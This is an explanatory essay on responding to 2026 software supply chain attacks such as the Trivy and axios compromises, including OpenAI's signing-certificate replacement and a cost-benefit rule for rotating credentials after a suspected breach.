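Outside DNS data comes from companies that collect lookups from many networks. It is most useful in combination with other data. For example, a company that has connection logs but no DNS logs of its own can use the outside data to find the IP addresses that the attacker's domain had on 24 March, then search its connection logs for those addresses.

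Registry records can narrow the exposure window, but they need careful reading. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers who downloaded certain Trivy images between 18:24 UTC on 19 March and 01:36 on 23 March, but it puts the images' removal at about 08:00 that day. Docker may have had a good reason for the earlier cutoff, but a company can extend the search of its own records to 08:00 with little extra work.

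Timestamps are weaker evidence, but comparing them can expose a forgery. The attackers who redirected the version tags of trivy-action copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so anyone who checked only the dates would have seen nothing odd. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the forged commits had dates from 2021 and other earlier years, but each built on a commit from March 2026.

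Failing to find a trace of malware is weak evidence of safety if the malware rarely leaves that trace. The Trivy malware tried to create a public repository called tpcp-docs in the victim's GitHub account, and upload the stolen data there, only if it could not reach its usual server and had a suitable GitHub token. A company that finds this repository has probably lost data. But if the malware created one in only 5 per cent of thefts, failing to find it would reduce a 30 per cent chance of theft only to 28.9 per cent.

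### OpenAI's signing certificate

On 31 March 2026, one of OpenAI's GitHub workflows downloaded and ran a backdoored version of the JavaScript package axios. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI used the workflow to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, so the workflow had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The attacker had probably not stolen the certificate, but OpenAI still had to decide what to do about it.

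OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware "likely" failed to steal the certificate. OpenAI based this on when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and other factors it doesn't name. Presumably the malware ran when there was no certificate to steal.

OpenAI's explanation is stronger evidence than a search that found nothing, because it gives a reason the theft would have failed. But outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not publish the times. A backdoor can also keep running after the installation and steal something valuable that becomes available later. OpenAI may have ruled this out, but it did not explain how.

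OpenAI also used Apple's records. Apple checks Mac software for malware before release, a step called notarization, and macOS by default blocks new apps that haven't passed. OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with the exposed material and confirmed that it had expected all of them. This is good evidence that nobody had used the material to get a fake app notarized, but somebody could still have had a copy and been waiting to use it.

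OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, because a thief could have used it to make malware look like a genuine OpenAI app. Everyone with one of the Mac apps had to update by 8 May, after which older versions might stop working. OpenAI delayed fully revoking the old certificate because doing so at once could have stopped people from installing its real apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it blocked new notarizations with the old certificate, which removed most of the danger with little disruption to users.

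Five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced that it would replace its signing certificates again. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware that reached two employees' devices through a different JavaScript package. This time OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had stolen some credentials from its code repositories. The affected repositories also contained signing certificates, so Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had introduced new protections after the axios attack but had not yet extended them to those two devices.

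### Whether to replace credentials or rebuild machines

Let q be the chance of a compromise after the search, C the cost of a precaution, and L the further loss that it would prevent if there had been a compromise. The precaution is worth taking if:

q × L > C

L excludes data the attacker already has, because replacing a key doesn't recover that data. Suppose a company is considering two precautions and makes the following estimates.

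| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if compromised | Worth taking if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 40 keys | $8,000 | $500,000 | 1.6% |
| Rebuild 200 machines | $60,000 | $400,000 | 15% |

With 40 per cent coverage, q was 21.5 per cent, so the company should replace the keys and rebuild the machines. With 95 per cent coverage, q was 5.9 per cent. The company should still replace the keys, because that costs $8,000 and the expected loss is about $29,000. It should not rebuild the machines, because that would cost $60,000 to prevent an expected loss of about $23,000.

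The search therefore affects the decision about the machines but not the one about the keys. If the initial probability of compromise is 30 per cent, finding nothing would make replacing the keys a waste of money only if the search had a detection probability above 96 per cent, which few companies could honestly claim. The company should replace the keys before searching.

Many publishers recommend assuming that secrets were exposed. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, told users to treat every secret that an affected pipeline could reach as exposed if a compromised version might have run. LiteLLM gave similar advice to anyone who had installed its malicious releases. This advice is easy to follow, doesn't require estimating p, and protects companies whose logs are worse than they think.

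Aqua replaced Trivy's credentials after an earlier break-in, which it disclosed on 1 March, but the replacement was incomplete, and the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish the malicious releases of 19 March. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets. A company should therefore revoke its old credentials before it issues new ones, and issue the new ones only to machines it trusts.

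Rebuilding machines without revoking credentials can fail for a similar reason. In CISA's 2026 tests, neither organisation had mature procedures for revoking access tokens. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* reports that the testers therefore still had cloud access after defenders had removed them from other systems.

Still, a company has good reasons not to rebuild every machine and replace every credential after each warning. Malicious packages now appear so often that it might never finish. Rebuilding also destroys evidence unless someone copies the disks first. Some credentials are hard to replace safely. CISA explains that the master password for a Windows network's login system must be changed twice, more than ten hours apart under default settings, and that a mistake can break the network. The organisation CISA tested in 2022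 had not changed this password at one site for over a decade.

Routine replacement can also become a formality. At the same organisation, CISA's team saw a user make a mandatory password change by altering only the last character. Frequent forced updates may also teach people to install anything they are prompted to install. When OpenAI asked its users to update, it also had to warn them about fake installers.

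When malicious code may have run on a machine, the best general rule is to replace every credential it could have reached. The rule also calls for rebuilding the machine if there is evidence that the code ran, or if log coverage is poor and the machine is valuable. Companies can reduce the work of replacing credentials in advance by using ones that expire within an hour, which don't need to be replaced and give an attacker little time to use them.

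### "No evidence of access" and "evidence of no access"

Companies often announce after an attack that they have "no evidence" that anyone accessed customer data. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, points out that this could mean investigators searched plenty of records and consider access very unlikely, or that the company keeps no useful records. In the first case d is high, and in the second it is zero. A clean search is evidence of absence whenever d is above zero, though it may be very weak evidence, so Rapid7 goes too far in repeating the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

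Evidence that no access occurred requires checking a record that would have captured it. Asked whether anyone had compromised its products or user data, OpenAI answered "No" and then wrote that it had found no evidence of this. The "No" is a claim about what happened, while the rest describes the result of a search. OpenAI's claim about notarization after the axios attack is better supported, because it had checked every event on a list kept for that purpose.

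Breach notices generally give readers little detail. IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting* (2026) describes a "no comment" crisis, even though all 50 US states have breach laws. A company could say much more in three sentences: "We have complete records of changes to our cloud account from 24 March to 11 August, and found no use of the exposed keys in them. We did not record reads of individual files, so we cannot tell whether anyone copied customer data. We have replaced all the keys."
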